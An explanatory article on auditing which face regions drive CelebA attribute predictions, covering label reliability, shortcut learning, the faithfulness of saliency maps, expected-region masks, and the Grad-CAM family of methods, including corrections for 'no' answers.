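# Auditing which face regions drive attribute predictions, and how far attention maps can be trusted

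## Face attribute classifiers and the maps drawn from them

A face attribute classifier is a model that takes a photograph of a face and gives a yes-or-no answer for each label on a fixed list, such as "smiling", "wearing lipstick", "young" or "male". Developers use the answers to search image collections, to help match faces, to train programs that generate portraits, and to study bias in other face software. A classifier's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right on a test set of labelled photographs kept out of training. It does not show which part of the picture an answer depended on. To find that out, an auditor can draw a map of the regions behind an answer and compare it with the regions a person would expect, such as the mouth for lipstick or the top of the head for a hat. The value of this comparison depends heavily on how the map was made, and the term "attention map"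 is used for several quite different things.

### From a photograph to forty answers

Much of the work on auditing these classifiers uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which passes an image through many layers of small filters that each respond to some pattern in a small window. The grid of positions shrinks through the layers while the number of patterns grows. In the design introduced by *Deep Residual Learning* (2016), an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 112 by 112 cells, then 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7. Each of the 49 final cells holds 2,048 numbers, one for every pattern the last layers can detect. The 7 by 7 grid of values for a single pattern is called a feature map, and it shows roughly where in the image that pattern appeared.

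Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and a mouth may fill two or three cells. Because every layer of filters mixes neighbouring positions, a cell over the mouth also carries some information about the chin and cheeks. A map made from this grid can separate the mouth from the forehead but can hardly separate the upper lip from the lower.

The network then averages each feature map over its 49 cells. This leaves a list of 2,048 numbers with no explicit record of place, so methods that look for the regions behind an answer usually use the grid from before the averaging. The original ResNet-50 turned the list into scores for a thousand kinds of object. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, started from a network trained on such objects and added a layer with forty outputs, one per face attribute. Each output multiplies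 the incoming numbers by its own learned weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get a sum called the logit. A logit above zero means "yes". A standard formula converts the logit into a probability, with zero corresponding to one half.

This arrangement matters to an auditor for two reasons. First, all forty answers draw on the same features, so the network can use anything it has learned to detect for "male" when it predicts "wearing lipstick". Second, the constant doesn't correspond to any place in the picture, so when an answer rests mainly on the constant, there is no region for a map to highlight. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this was happening for many "no" answers on rare attributes.

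### CelebA and its labels

Nearly all of the relevant experiments use CelebA, a dataset that Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with forty yes-or-no attributes. The standard split keeps all pictures of one person in the same part. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on making classifiers more robust, gives the sizes as 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation and 19,962 for testing. When Liu and colleagues located the important regions for each attribute in their own network, they found that "bags under eyes" and "wearing necklace" gave compact regions, while "young", "male" and "attractive" spread over the whole face.

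Some labels are much more common than others. In the figures that Zhang and colleagues list, 83 percent of the images are labeled "no beard", 78 percent "young", 48 percent "smiling" and 47 percent "wearing lipstick", but only 6.5 percent "eyeglasses" and 2.3 percent "bald". A program that always answered "not bald" would be right almost 98 percent of the time.

The labels are also strongly correlated. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, computed the correlations between labels across the whole dataset. Lipstick and heavy makeup correlate at 0.802, smiling and high cheekbones at 0.683, and lipstick and "male" at −0.789. Given the label frequencies, the last correlation implies that about 0.3 percent of the images show men wearing lipstick and about 11 percent show women without it. A rule that ignored the lips and predicted lipstick for every woman and no man would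 therefore be right on roughly 88 percent of the images, compared with the 93 percent that Liu and colleagues reported for their own system on this attribute.

Park and He treat the "male" label as a record of how somebody classified a person's appearance, not as that person's sex or gender identity, and they treat "attractive" as a subjective judgment. Very little is known about who made these judgments or how. Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" supplied the labels.

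Label reliability varies widely between attributes, and an auditor should know how reliable the labels are for any attribute under study. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two agreed at least 95 percent of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They differed on 3 images for eyeglasses, 133 for lipstick, 141 for smiling, and 512 for high cheekbones, which is no better than chance. Wu and colleagues then checked the distributed labels for attributes that people can label consistently, and found that about 43 percent of a sample marked "bald" were wrong. For necklaces, neckties and earrings, they suspected that the original annotators may have worked from the full photograph, while researchers use a version cropped to the face. If so, some labels depend on objects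 outside the image the network receives, so the correct region is missing and the network can fit those labels only through other cues or by memorising them.

### Shortcuts, and what accuracy by group can show

The gender rule for lipstick is an example of a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that classifies cows well but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most of its training pictures showed cows on grass, so it had learned to rely on the grass. In another example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token on the image, and how common pneumonia was there.

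Ordinary testing does not catch this because the training and test sets usually come from randomly splitting one collection. The test photographs then have the same coincidences as the training photographs, so a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them scores as well as one that recognizes the cows themselves. Geirhos and colleagues argue that only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish the two networks, and that larger datasets do not solve the problem. When two rules fit the training data equally well, the data do not show which one the network's makers intended.

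One response is to test separately on groups in which the coincidence fails. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) does this with CelebA's hair colour and gender labels, which give four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Blond men are by far the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, compared with 22,880 for blond women. A standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 94.8 percent, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 41.1 percent. It had fitted the training images almost perfectly in every group, including blond men, so the failure was in generalising to new faces. The benchmark is still in regular use. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies it to models that link images with text and notes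 that blond men typically score lowest, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) applies it to a new training method.

The measure can rest on few images. The test split has only 180 blond men, so 41.1 percent accuracy means 74 correct answers, and sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. If men wearing lipstick are as rare in the test split as in the whole dataset, there are even fewer images of them, about fifty.

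Even with plenty of images, though, a low score for a group shows that something is wrong but not which cue the network is using. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The same drop in accuracy on land birds over water could have any of three causes. The network may be relying on the whole background, or on one thing in it, such as a boat. Or it may be using the bird, as intended, but the birds over water are mostly in flight and therefore smaller and harder to classify.

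Errors on blond men have the same range of possible explanations. A network might treat a masculine face as evidence against blond hair. It might depend on long hair or makeup, which correlate with both "blond" and "not male". Or it might use hair colour correctly but fail because short hair leaves less of it to detect. Serianni and colleagues cite earlier work that found hair length and visible hair area to be hidden biases in CelebA, and neither is among the forty labels. An auditor who has only the labels can't group images by an unlabelled cue. Maps are supposed to fill this gap, since a map of regions doesn't need a label for the cue.

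Gender is a difficult cue to map because a network may tell men from women by the brows, jaw, hair and mouth all at once. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for finding and correcting shortcuts, including artificial ones such as a watermark stamped in one place on the photograph. It describes gender as arguably the most complex shortcut of the set.

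### Three things called an attention map

The phrase "attention map" covers three kinds of object, and papers do not always make clear which they mean.

Some convolutional networks contain a small extra component that computes a weight for each location and multiplies the features there by it. These weights form a spatial attention map. The network learns to compute them during training and uses them in every prediction. In principle, an auditor can use the map to see how strongly the network passed on the features at each location in a given photograph. But networks often use a single map for all forty attributes, and a shared map can't explain why the network predicted "smiling" but not "eyeglasses".

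Self-attention is used in transformers, a different family of networks. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's description with a weighted mix of the descriptions of all the patches. Each weight measures how much one patch contributed to another's update at one stage of the computation. The weights can show, for example, which patches contributed most to the update of the left-eye patch in the fifth layer. A common configuration has 196 patches and 12 layers, each with 12 parallel sets of weights, which gives 144 tables of weights for one photograph. Producing a single picture of "where the model attended" requires choosing which tables to use and how to combine them.

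A saliency map, by contrast, is an estimate of how much each region mattered to one chosen output, and it takes no part in the classification. An auditor computes it from a trained model. Grad-CAM, the most common method for face attributes, uses the feature maps and the logit's sensitivity to changes in them. Of the three kinds of map, only the saliency map is specific to one output by construction, and it needs no special component in the network. However, different methods can give different saliency maps for the same model and photograph.

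In *Attention IoU*, Serianni and colleagues call their Grad-CAM results attention maps throughout, but the networks they studied are ordinary ResNets, which have no attention weights. Evidence about whether self-attention explains a transformer's decisions therefore doesn't bear directly on their findings, nor do their findings bear directly on that question.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any map can be judged on two separate qualities, plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The terms also apply to face classifiers. Suppose a classifier predicts "wearing lipstick" by inferring from the whole face whether the person is a woman. A map that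 highlights the mouth would match the auditor's expectations but misrepresent how the model made the prediction. A map spread over the eyes, brows and hair would be much more accurate, even though it would look like a failure of the method. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, because people act on it; their example is a judge who takes an explanation of a reoffending prediction at face value.

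The auditor also can't tell whether a map is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They extend the objection to any test of faithfulness that relies on human-provided answers, because those answers bring in beliefs about what the model *should* do. In a face audit, an expected-region mask expresses such a belief, since it marks the part of the image that the auditor says in advance should decide an attribute. Good overlap between map and mask counts in the classifier's favour only if the map is faithful, and the overlap can't establish that it is.

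Serianni and colleagues point out that their maps show only location, not colour, shape or texture, and Park and He give the same caution about their own Grad-CAM results. Even a perfectly faithful map centred on the mouth could therefore come from a network that detects red lips or from one that detects the absence of a moustache.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a claim that some component is interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other. This includes claims about the weights inside a model, even though those weights take part in the computation. In a face classifier, a spatial attention map may give the forehead a high weight while the later layers make almost no use of the forehead's features to predict the attribute.

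There is no direct way to check whether a map reflects the model's reasoning, because nobody has an independent record of that reasoning to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as still an open validation problem, which researchers approach through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies what it explains. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. On that view, an auditor might have good grounds to rely on Grad-CAM for eyeglasses in frontal photographs but few grounds to rely on it for "young" in profile photographs.

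## Deciding in advance which regions should matter

An auditor who sees a map before deciding what it should show can explain almost any result. If the map for "wearing lipstick" highlights the mouth, the auditor can say the network detects lipstick. If it highlights the eyes, the auditor can say that people who wear lipstick often wear eye makeup. If it covers the whole face, the auditor can say the network responds to makeup in general. All of these explanations are reasonable, so no map could have been evidence against the classifier.

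Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use saliency maps as one of two case studies of this problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They want researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that a test could prove wrong. By contrast, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey of how researchers use saliency maps on game-playing programs, describes a team that concluded from a map that its program noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could show this to be false. Researchers who know about the problem can still fall into it. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of text models, the researchers admit that they thought highly of a map when it marked the words they would have marked, and were disappointed when it didn't.

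An expectation has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists clear criteria for success or failure among the requirements for a falsifiable claim. In a face audit, this means writing down the expected-region mask, the photographs it applies to, a value to compare the result with, and the result that would count as failure. The audit needs a comparison value because several kinds of explanation methods can produce plausible-looking results even from networks with random weights, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A bright patch on the mouth is therefore weak evidence until the auditor compares it with what some other explanation would predict.

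### Which attributes have a region

To place a mask, the auditor can ask which part of the picture, if changed alone, would change the correct answer. Many attributes depend on a small region. For eyeglasses it is the strip across the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and for "mouth slightly open" it is the mouth. Kalayeh, Gong and Shah (2017), in *Improving Facial Attribute Prediction Using Semantic Segmentation*, trained an attribute classifier together with a network that divides the face into parts, and used the parts to guide the classifier to where each attribute appears. Their classifier outperformed earlier ones on CelebA, which suggests that the expected regions hold much of the useful information.

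"Young" and "male" are diffuse attributes. Wrinkles, grey hair and jaw shape can all affect the prediction, and none decides it alone. A mask that covers every candidate region has to cover the whole head, so nearly any map passes. In one network that Zhang and colleagues tested, maps for "male" had more than 98 percent of their weight inside the head mask. For diffuse attributes, a list of regions that should *not* matter is more useful. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) introduce *FaceX*, a method that averages maps over many photographs by face region. They consider that earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses ideally should not determine a gender prediction. An auditor could add the background and the corners of the picture to that list.

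For a contested attribute such as "attractive", "the expected region" has no clear meaning. The two people who labelled 1,000 images for Wu and colleagues disagreed about attractiveness on 377 of them. A mask would represent the auditor's theory of beauty, or a guess about the taste of CelebA's original annotators. A map can still show which regions the network uses, but the auditor has no standard for calling those regions wrong.

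Everyone knows where cheekbones are, but the two annotators disagreed on the "high cheekbones" label for about half the images. CelebA's own labels are more consistent. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset, and the labels for high cheekbones conflicted in only 343 pairs. One person may have labelled both pictures in many pairs, or the original annotators may have followed an unpublished rule. Because this label correlates strongly with "smiling", the rule could have involved smiles. The mouth would then be a reasonable region for predicting the label but not for judging cheekbones, and the auditor would have to decide which of the two the mask is for.

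### Blocks, drawn masks and predicted masks

Coarse blocks are the easiest masks to make. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from 32-by-32-pixel squares, each the size of one cell in the network's final grid. Nine masks cover 37 of the 40 attributes, and the other three attributes have a mask each. The lips mask is used for "wearing lipstick", "smiling", "big lips", "mustache" and "mouth slightly open", while the eyes mask is used for "bangs" as well as "eyeglasses". Zhang and colleagues kept only faces looking nearly straight at the camera, 10,458 of the 19,962 test images, so that features would line up when they averaged the maps. Fixed blocks need this restriction anyway, because the mouth moves out of its blocks when the head turns. The main drawback is that the audit covers only about half the test images. Most of the error arises because blocks large enough for the mouth also include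 the skin around it, so weight on that skin is counted as weight on the lips.

Hand-drawn masks follow the outline of each face. *MaskGAN* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset CelebAMask-HQ, for which annotators divided 30,000 CelebA photographs into 19 classes, including hair, nose, upper lip, necklace and background. The team checked every mask and had annotators refine them over several rounds, but worked at 512 by 512 pixels instead of the original 1,024 by 1,024 to limit the cost. An auditor who uses these masks can test only on these photographs and has to keep the test images out of the network's training data. The masks also have no classes for cheeks, chin, forehead, beard or moustache, and Serianni and colleagues found directly matching masks for only 17 of the 40 attributes.

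Drawn masks also contain errors. When something partly covered a feature, the annotators guessed the outline of the hidden part. If a microphone hides half of a mouth, any weight the map puts on that part of the microphone counts as weight on the mouth. *SegFace* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2024) also shows examples where the drawn mask is faulty and its program's prediction is more accurate.

Face-parsing models such as SegFace assign every pixel of a face image to a part, such as the hair or the upper lip, so auditors can use photographs that nobody has outlined. Sarridis and colleagues use drawn masks where they exist and otherwise a parser built on FaRL, a model introduced in *General Facial Representation Learning in a Visual-Linguistic Manner* (2021). A parser's accuracy is usually measured by its F1 score, which combines the share of pixels assigned to a part that are correct with the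 share of that part's true pixels that the parser finds. On the CelebAMask-HQ dataset, the best version of FaRL scores about 90 out of 100 for each lip, but 76 for earrings and 70 for necklaces. SegFace scores about the same on lips and earrings but 63 on necklaces, and its necklace score drops to 53 when the input image shrinks from 512 to 224 pixels across.

Errors in the lip masks should have little effect on an audit, because the auditor has to reduce any mask to the map's coarse grid before comparing them. Necklaces are a bigger problem. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, an F1 score of 70 means that 30 percent of the mask is not necklace and 30 percent of the necklace lies outside the mask. A map that fell exactly on the necklace would then score lower because of the parser's mistakes. The parser can also miss a necklace completely. Sarridis and colleagues average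 each region only over photographs in which it is present, so these photographs would be left out, and the result would describe only necklaces that are easy to see.

### When the answer is "no"

Which region should show that someone is *not* wearing a necklace is less obvious. A mask drawn around the necklace is empty when there is no necklace. Serianni and colleagues had this problem with eyeglasses. They averaged over all test images, most of which show no eyeglasses, so the eyeglasses mask had a low score for the eyeglasses attribute, even though its score for every other attribute was lower. The usual substitute is the area where the object would be, such as the neck for a necklace or the ears for earrings. Zhang and colleagues do this automatically, since they use the same blocks whether the answer is yes or no.

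The two answers still differ. A few visible links are enough to show that a necklace is present, but ruling one out requires the whole neck. Any features that respond to necklaces will be inactive when there is none, so a map built from active features may show nothing on the neck even if the network depends on that region. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason why maps for "no" are less concentrated: necklaces and earrings correlate with gender, which the network can judge better from the full face than from the neck or ears.

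A low score on the neck can come from either a limitation of the map or a shortcut. For "no" answers, it is safer to define failure as a large share of weight in a specific wrong region, such as the eyes and brows. The auditor should also sort answers by whether the object is present, not by the wording of the label, because "yes" to "no beard" means there is no beard.

### When the labels are wrong

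A network can miss the expected region because its training labels were wrong. A human check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) put the overall accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85 percent, and the labels for some attributes are much less accurate. Wu and colleagues found no visible necklace in 55.8 percent of the cropped images they checked that were labelled "wearing necklace". They propose a third label, "information not visible", which they gave to 797 images where something hid the mouth. An auditor can likewise remove photographs in which the expected region is not visible.

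Wu and colleagues also tested how correcting the labels changes a map. About 21 percent of the images they checked that were labelled "no" for "mouth slightly open" showed an open mouth. Correcting the labels across the dataset raised the share of images labelled as open-mouthed from 48 to 63 percent. They trained the same kind of network on the original and the corrected labels, then averaged each network's maps over the test images. The average map was centred on the mouth with the corrected labels but had no visible focus there with the original ones. They concluded that the network trained on the original labels had learned a different concept.

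The labels may not fully explain the missing focus, though. The network trained on the original labels still matched them on 94 percent of test images, which would be difficult without information from the mouth. Zhang and colleagues also trained on the original labels, but with a different network and map method, and more than half of the weight in their maps for this attribute fell in the lips blocks. The missing focus could be partly an error in the map. An auditor should at least check a sample of the labels by hand before calling an unexpected map evidence of a shortcut.

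### Whether a classifier should look where people look

Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, compared the face regions people chose with those highlighted in a classifier's saliency maps. They trained a network to identify 17 actors, rather than to predict attributes, and computed maps for 15 test photographs of each. Online workers saw the same photographs and drew a box around the most recognisable and distinctive feature, giving 5,354 responses. The workers consistently chose the area around the eyes. The network's maps varied more from actor to actor, sometimes highlighting forehead wrinkles or one eye much more than the other. Even after subtracting the workers' average pattern and the network's, Sun and colleagues saw no consistent match between the two.

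This is limited evidence against expecting people and networks to agree. The actors were few and racially homogeneous, and the comparison was visual. The network only had to separate 17 people, whereas the workers had a lifetime of experience with faces. Drawing one box also differs from measuring how sensitive an output is to each pixel, and Sun and colleagues note that people may not know which features they use. Attributes could well give a different result, since most people would probably draw the box for lipstick around the mouth.

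Local attributes give the strongest reason to expect a good classifier to use the same regions as people. Lipstick is by definition on the lips, so a classifier that predicts it from any other region is using a shortcut.

However, useful evidence can lie outside the obvious region. A smile also raises the cheeks and creases the skin around the eyes, and a network that uses these signs isn't making a mistake. A classifier can also use the right region and still perform badly. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested missed 68 percent of the faces labelled "narrow eyes", although about half the weight in its maps for "yes" answers was on the eye blocks. The mask is easier to defend if it is based on what the attribute means rather than on where people look. For "smiling", the auditor would then decide beforehand whether cheeks and eyes belong in the mask.

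### An audit statement for "wearing lipstick"

The main rival explanation for a lipstick prediction is the gender rule, so it is natural to compare the lipstick map with the same network's map for "male" on the same photographs. Both maps should be scored with the lips mask, because scores from masks of different sizes are not comparable.

Women without lipstick are the most useful group, since the gender rule gives the wrong answer for them. If CelebAMask-HQ has the same proportions as CelebA, a test set of 4,500 photographs would include about 500 of these women but only about 13 men with lipstick, too few for a separate result. Annotators sometimes disagree about lipstick, so two people should recheck the labels for this group. The ten-point margin below is a judgement. The auditor could base it on a trial with other photographs but must fix it before seeing the test maps. The lips also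 help to distinguish men from women, so a network that does detect lipstick could fail this test. The statement therefore specifies what happens after a failure.

> The auditor expects this network to rely on the lips more when it predicts "wearing lipstick" than when it predicts "male". The test uses CelebAMask-HQ photographs that were not in the training data and in which the lips are visible. The mask combines the drawn upper lip, lower lip and mouth, reduced to the grid of the map. Each map's score is the average share of its weight that falls inside the mask, and the auditor compares the lipstick and "male" scores on the same photographs. The auditor reports "yes" answers, "no" answers and women without lipstick separately. For "yes" answers, the expectation fails if the lipstick score is less than ten percentage points above the "male" score, or if it is no higher than the share of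 the picture that the mask covers. If the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the scores includes ten points, the result is inconclusive. For "no" answers, the expectation fails if the lipstick map puts more weight on the eyes and brows than on the lips. After a failure, the auditor does not claim that the network uses gender until a test with altered lips supports it.

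## Computing a saliency map for a yes-or-no attribute

The lipstick test needs two maps of every photograph, one for "wearing lipstick" and one for "male". Most auditors would compute both with Grad-CAM. The method dates from 2016, but Serianni and colleagues used it on CelebA in 2025, and Park and He did so in 2026. *DiffCAM* (2025), which introduces a newer method, still lists Grad-CAM among the popular ones. Grad-CAM was designed for networks that pick one category out of many, but a face attribute classifier usually has a single output for each attribute. When the answer is "no", the standard method still highlights the evidence for "yes".

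### From the logit back to the grid

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016. CAM applies to networks that end the way ResNet-50 does, with averaged feature maps and one layer of weights. In symbols, the logit $z$ is

$$z = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j) \right) + b$$

where $f_k(i,j)$ is the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $N$ is the number of cells (49 in ResNet-50), $w_k$ is the attribute's weight for that feature map, and $b$ is the bias. The formula only adds and multiplies, so the sums can change places:

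$$z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} M(i,j) + b, \qquad M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k f_k(i,j)$$

The grid of values $M(i,j)$ is the class activation map. A positive cell pushes the logit towards "yes" and a negative cell pushes it towards "no". The average over all cells, plus the bias, equals the logit, so CAM involves no estimation at this last stage of the network.

The drawback is that a network must have this ending. Mahbub, Sarkar and Chellappa (2018), in *Segment-based Methods for Facial Attribute Detection from Partial Faces*, included averaging layers in their CelebA network partly because such layers help to localise attributes, and then used CAM to check which regions it focused on. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by replacing the learned weights with gradients. A gradient measures how much the logit would change if one value in a feature map rose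 slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and compute the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over the cells to get one weight per feature map: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \partial z / \partial f_k(i,j)$.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and replace negative values with zero: $L(i,j) = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k f_k(i,j)\right)$.
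4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends gradually from the centre of one cell to the next.

In a network that averages its feature maps and then applies a single layer of weights, the gradient is $w_k/N$ in every cell. Grad-CAM then produces the same map as CAM, but scaled down and without the negative values. Zhang and colleagues add the gradients instead of averaging them, which only multiplies the map by a constant.

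Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they expect those cells to belong to other categories. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog may lower the score for "cat", and a map for "cat" should leave it out. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended category and located objects less well.

### Maps for "no" answers

Dropping the dog in the cat and dog example loses nothing, because "dog" has its own output and map. An attribute such as "wearing hat" has only one output, so all the evidence that a person is *not* wearing a hat consists of negative contributions, which step 3 deletes. When the answer is "no", the map therefore shows only the evidence for "yes", which was too weak to decide the answer.

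Zhang and colleagues correct this by taking the gradient of the absolute value of the logit:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial |z|}{\partial f_k(i,j)}$$

For a "yes" answer, nothing changes. For a "no" answer, $|z|$ equals $-z$, so every weight changes sign and the map keeps the cells that pushed towards "no". The result is a predicted-class map, whereas the standard recipe gives a positive-class map. Serianni and colleagues use the same correction and justify it by noting that the probability of "no" is the standard probability formula applied to $-z$, so the corrected map matches the one a classifier with separate "yes" and "no" outputs would give for its predicted answer.

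A small example shows how much the two maps can differ. Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with one cell over the top of the head and one over the collar. The first map responds to hair, with values (2, 0), and the second responds to fabric, with values (0, 1). Their averages are 1 and 0.5. For "wearing hat", the weights are −1 and 1 and the bias is −0.5, so the logit is −1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and the network predicts "no".

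| | Top of the head | Collar |
|---|---|---|
| Hair feature × −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fabric feature × 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | −2 | 1 |
| Positive-class map | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted-class map | 2 | 0 |

The maps share no cells. The network predicted "no" because it detected hair on top of the head, which is sensible evidence. An auditor with only the positive-class map would think the network uses the collar to predict hats and might report a shortcut.

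Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs. For four attributes that their classifier predicted to be absent, the positive-class maps highlighted unexpected regions, while the predicted-class maps concentrated on the expected ones. The algebra supports the correction better than these pictures do, because matching expectations shows only that a map is plausible.

Selvaraju and colleagues had already described the same calculation as a way to find regions whose removal would make a network more confident in a category. They reversed the sign of the gradients and called the results counterfactual explanations. With a yes-or-no attribute, evidence against "yes" is evidence for "no", so a counterfactual map for "yes" also shows which regions support "no".

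The lipstick test needs the correction even when the network predicts "yes" for lipstick on a photograph of a woman, because it will usually predict "no" for "male" on the same photograph. Without the correction, the auditor would compare the evidence for lipstick with the evidence that she is a man.

However, the corrected map switches abruptly when the logit crosses zero. If the bias in the hat example were 0.6 instead of −0.5, the logit would be 0.1, the answer would be "yes", and the map would jump from the top of the head to the collar, even though the photograph was the same. Two nearly identical faces whose logits are near zero can therefore have completely different maps. For these faces, keeping the signed sums is more informative because they show the evidence for both answers.

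### What the bias contributes

In the hat example, the two cells contribute −1 and 0.5 to the logit, for a total of −0.5. The bias contributes the other half, −0.5, which neither map shows. The maps would look the same if the bias were −5, although the photograph would then hardly affect the answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that one of their classifiers showed, on average, no activation when it predicted the more common answer for "bushy eyebrows" or "blurry". They concluded from blank maps like these that such answers depend on the bias. If a blank map for the predicted class comes from the grid just before the averaging, the formula implies only that no cell favoured the answer. The cells may have contributed nothing, or they may have favoured the opposite answer and been outweighed by the bias.

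Other maps, such as those for "rosy cheeks", highlighted the corners of the picture, especially the bottom left. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use the corners as a second bias, because they contain nothing relevant to the attributes. If so, the corner cells should contribute about the same amount in every photograph. An auditor can check this. If the contributions vary a lot, the network may be responding to something in the background.

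An auditor can also report the bias, a single number per attribute, beside the map. Comparing it with the average of the signed cells shows how much of the logit the map leaves out. The FullGrad method also includes the biases of earlier layers, many of which act at particular places in the image, but the final bias still has no location. Zhang and colleagues planned to test FullGrad but found the available program too slow for a dataset of this size.

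### How the variants differ

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging in step 2. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 in two cells, and the gradients there are 4 and −2. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM highlights both cells equally, although the feature counts against the answer in the second. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

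$$H(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial f_k(i,j)} \, f_k(i,j)$$

It gives 4 and −2, so dropping negative values leaves only the first cell. This can happen in a network that has a separate weight for each position, for example if a dark patch supports "eyeglasses" at the eyes but not at the mouth.

Element-wise Grad-CAM uses the same products but drops the negative ones before adding. If one feature contributes 3 in a cell and another contributes −3, HiResCAM gives zero and element-wise Grad-CAM gives 3, so its maps include places where the evidence cancels out. Grad-CAM++ also leaves out features that count against the answer instead of subtracting them. It builds its weights from positive gradients only and uses second-order gradients, which measure how the gradients change.

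HiResCAM is proven faithful only for the last convolutional layer of a network with exactly one fully connected layer after it, meaning a layer in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. In that case, HiResCAM's values are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit, apart from the bias. There is no guarantee for networks with several such layers, and the CelebA classifier that Serianni and colleagues trained has two. The proof also applies to cells of the final grid, not pixels, so it cannot establish whether the mouth or the skin around it contributed to the logit.

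Draelos and Carin also asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a network without the averaging layer. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. But HiResCAM is exact for that network, so choosing a method by appearance or overlap would have meant picking the less accurate one.

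HiResCAM can do worse than Grad-CAM outside the scope of the proof. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven kinds of map on a transformer that classifies breast scans. In a deletion test, where lower scores are better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and HiResCAM scored 0.417.

### Four methods on one classifier

Zhang and colleagues applied all four gradient methods to the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained without adjustment for rare labels. The table gives the average share of the map that fell inside the expected-region mask when the classifier predicted "yes". The masks differ in size, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

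| Attribute | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | HiResCAM | Element-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.951 | 0.063 | 0.977 | 0.954 |
| Young | 0.330 | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.875 |
| Oval face | 0.733 | 0.070 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.710 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 0.750 |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.406 | 0.447 | 0.350 | 0.324 |

The choice of method makes little difference for eyeglasses, but a large one for "attractive": 95 percent of the map is on the head with Grad-CAM, and 6 percent with Grad-CAM++. Zhang and colleagues count a blank map as zero, so the 6 percent may be low because many of the Grad-CAM++ maps were blank, not because they highlighted the background.

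The choice of saliency method can also affect whether a fix appears to have worked. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network, giving rare labels more weight. For faces predicted to have a big nose, the Grad-CAM score was 0.621 for the first network and 0.596 for the second, which suggests that little had changed. But the Grad-CAM++ score fell from 0.647 to 0.060. Even in the second network, Grad-CAM++ failed to show evidence for common answers, which Zhang and colleagues regard as an artefact of the method.

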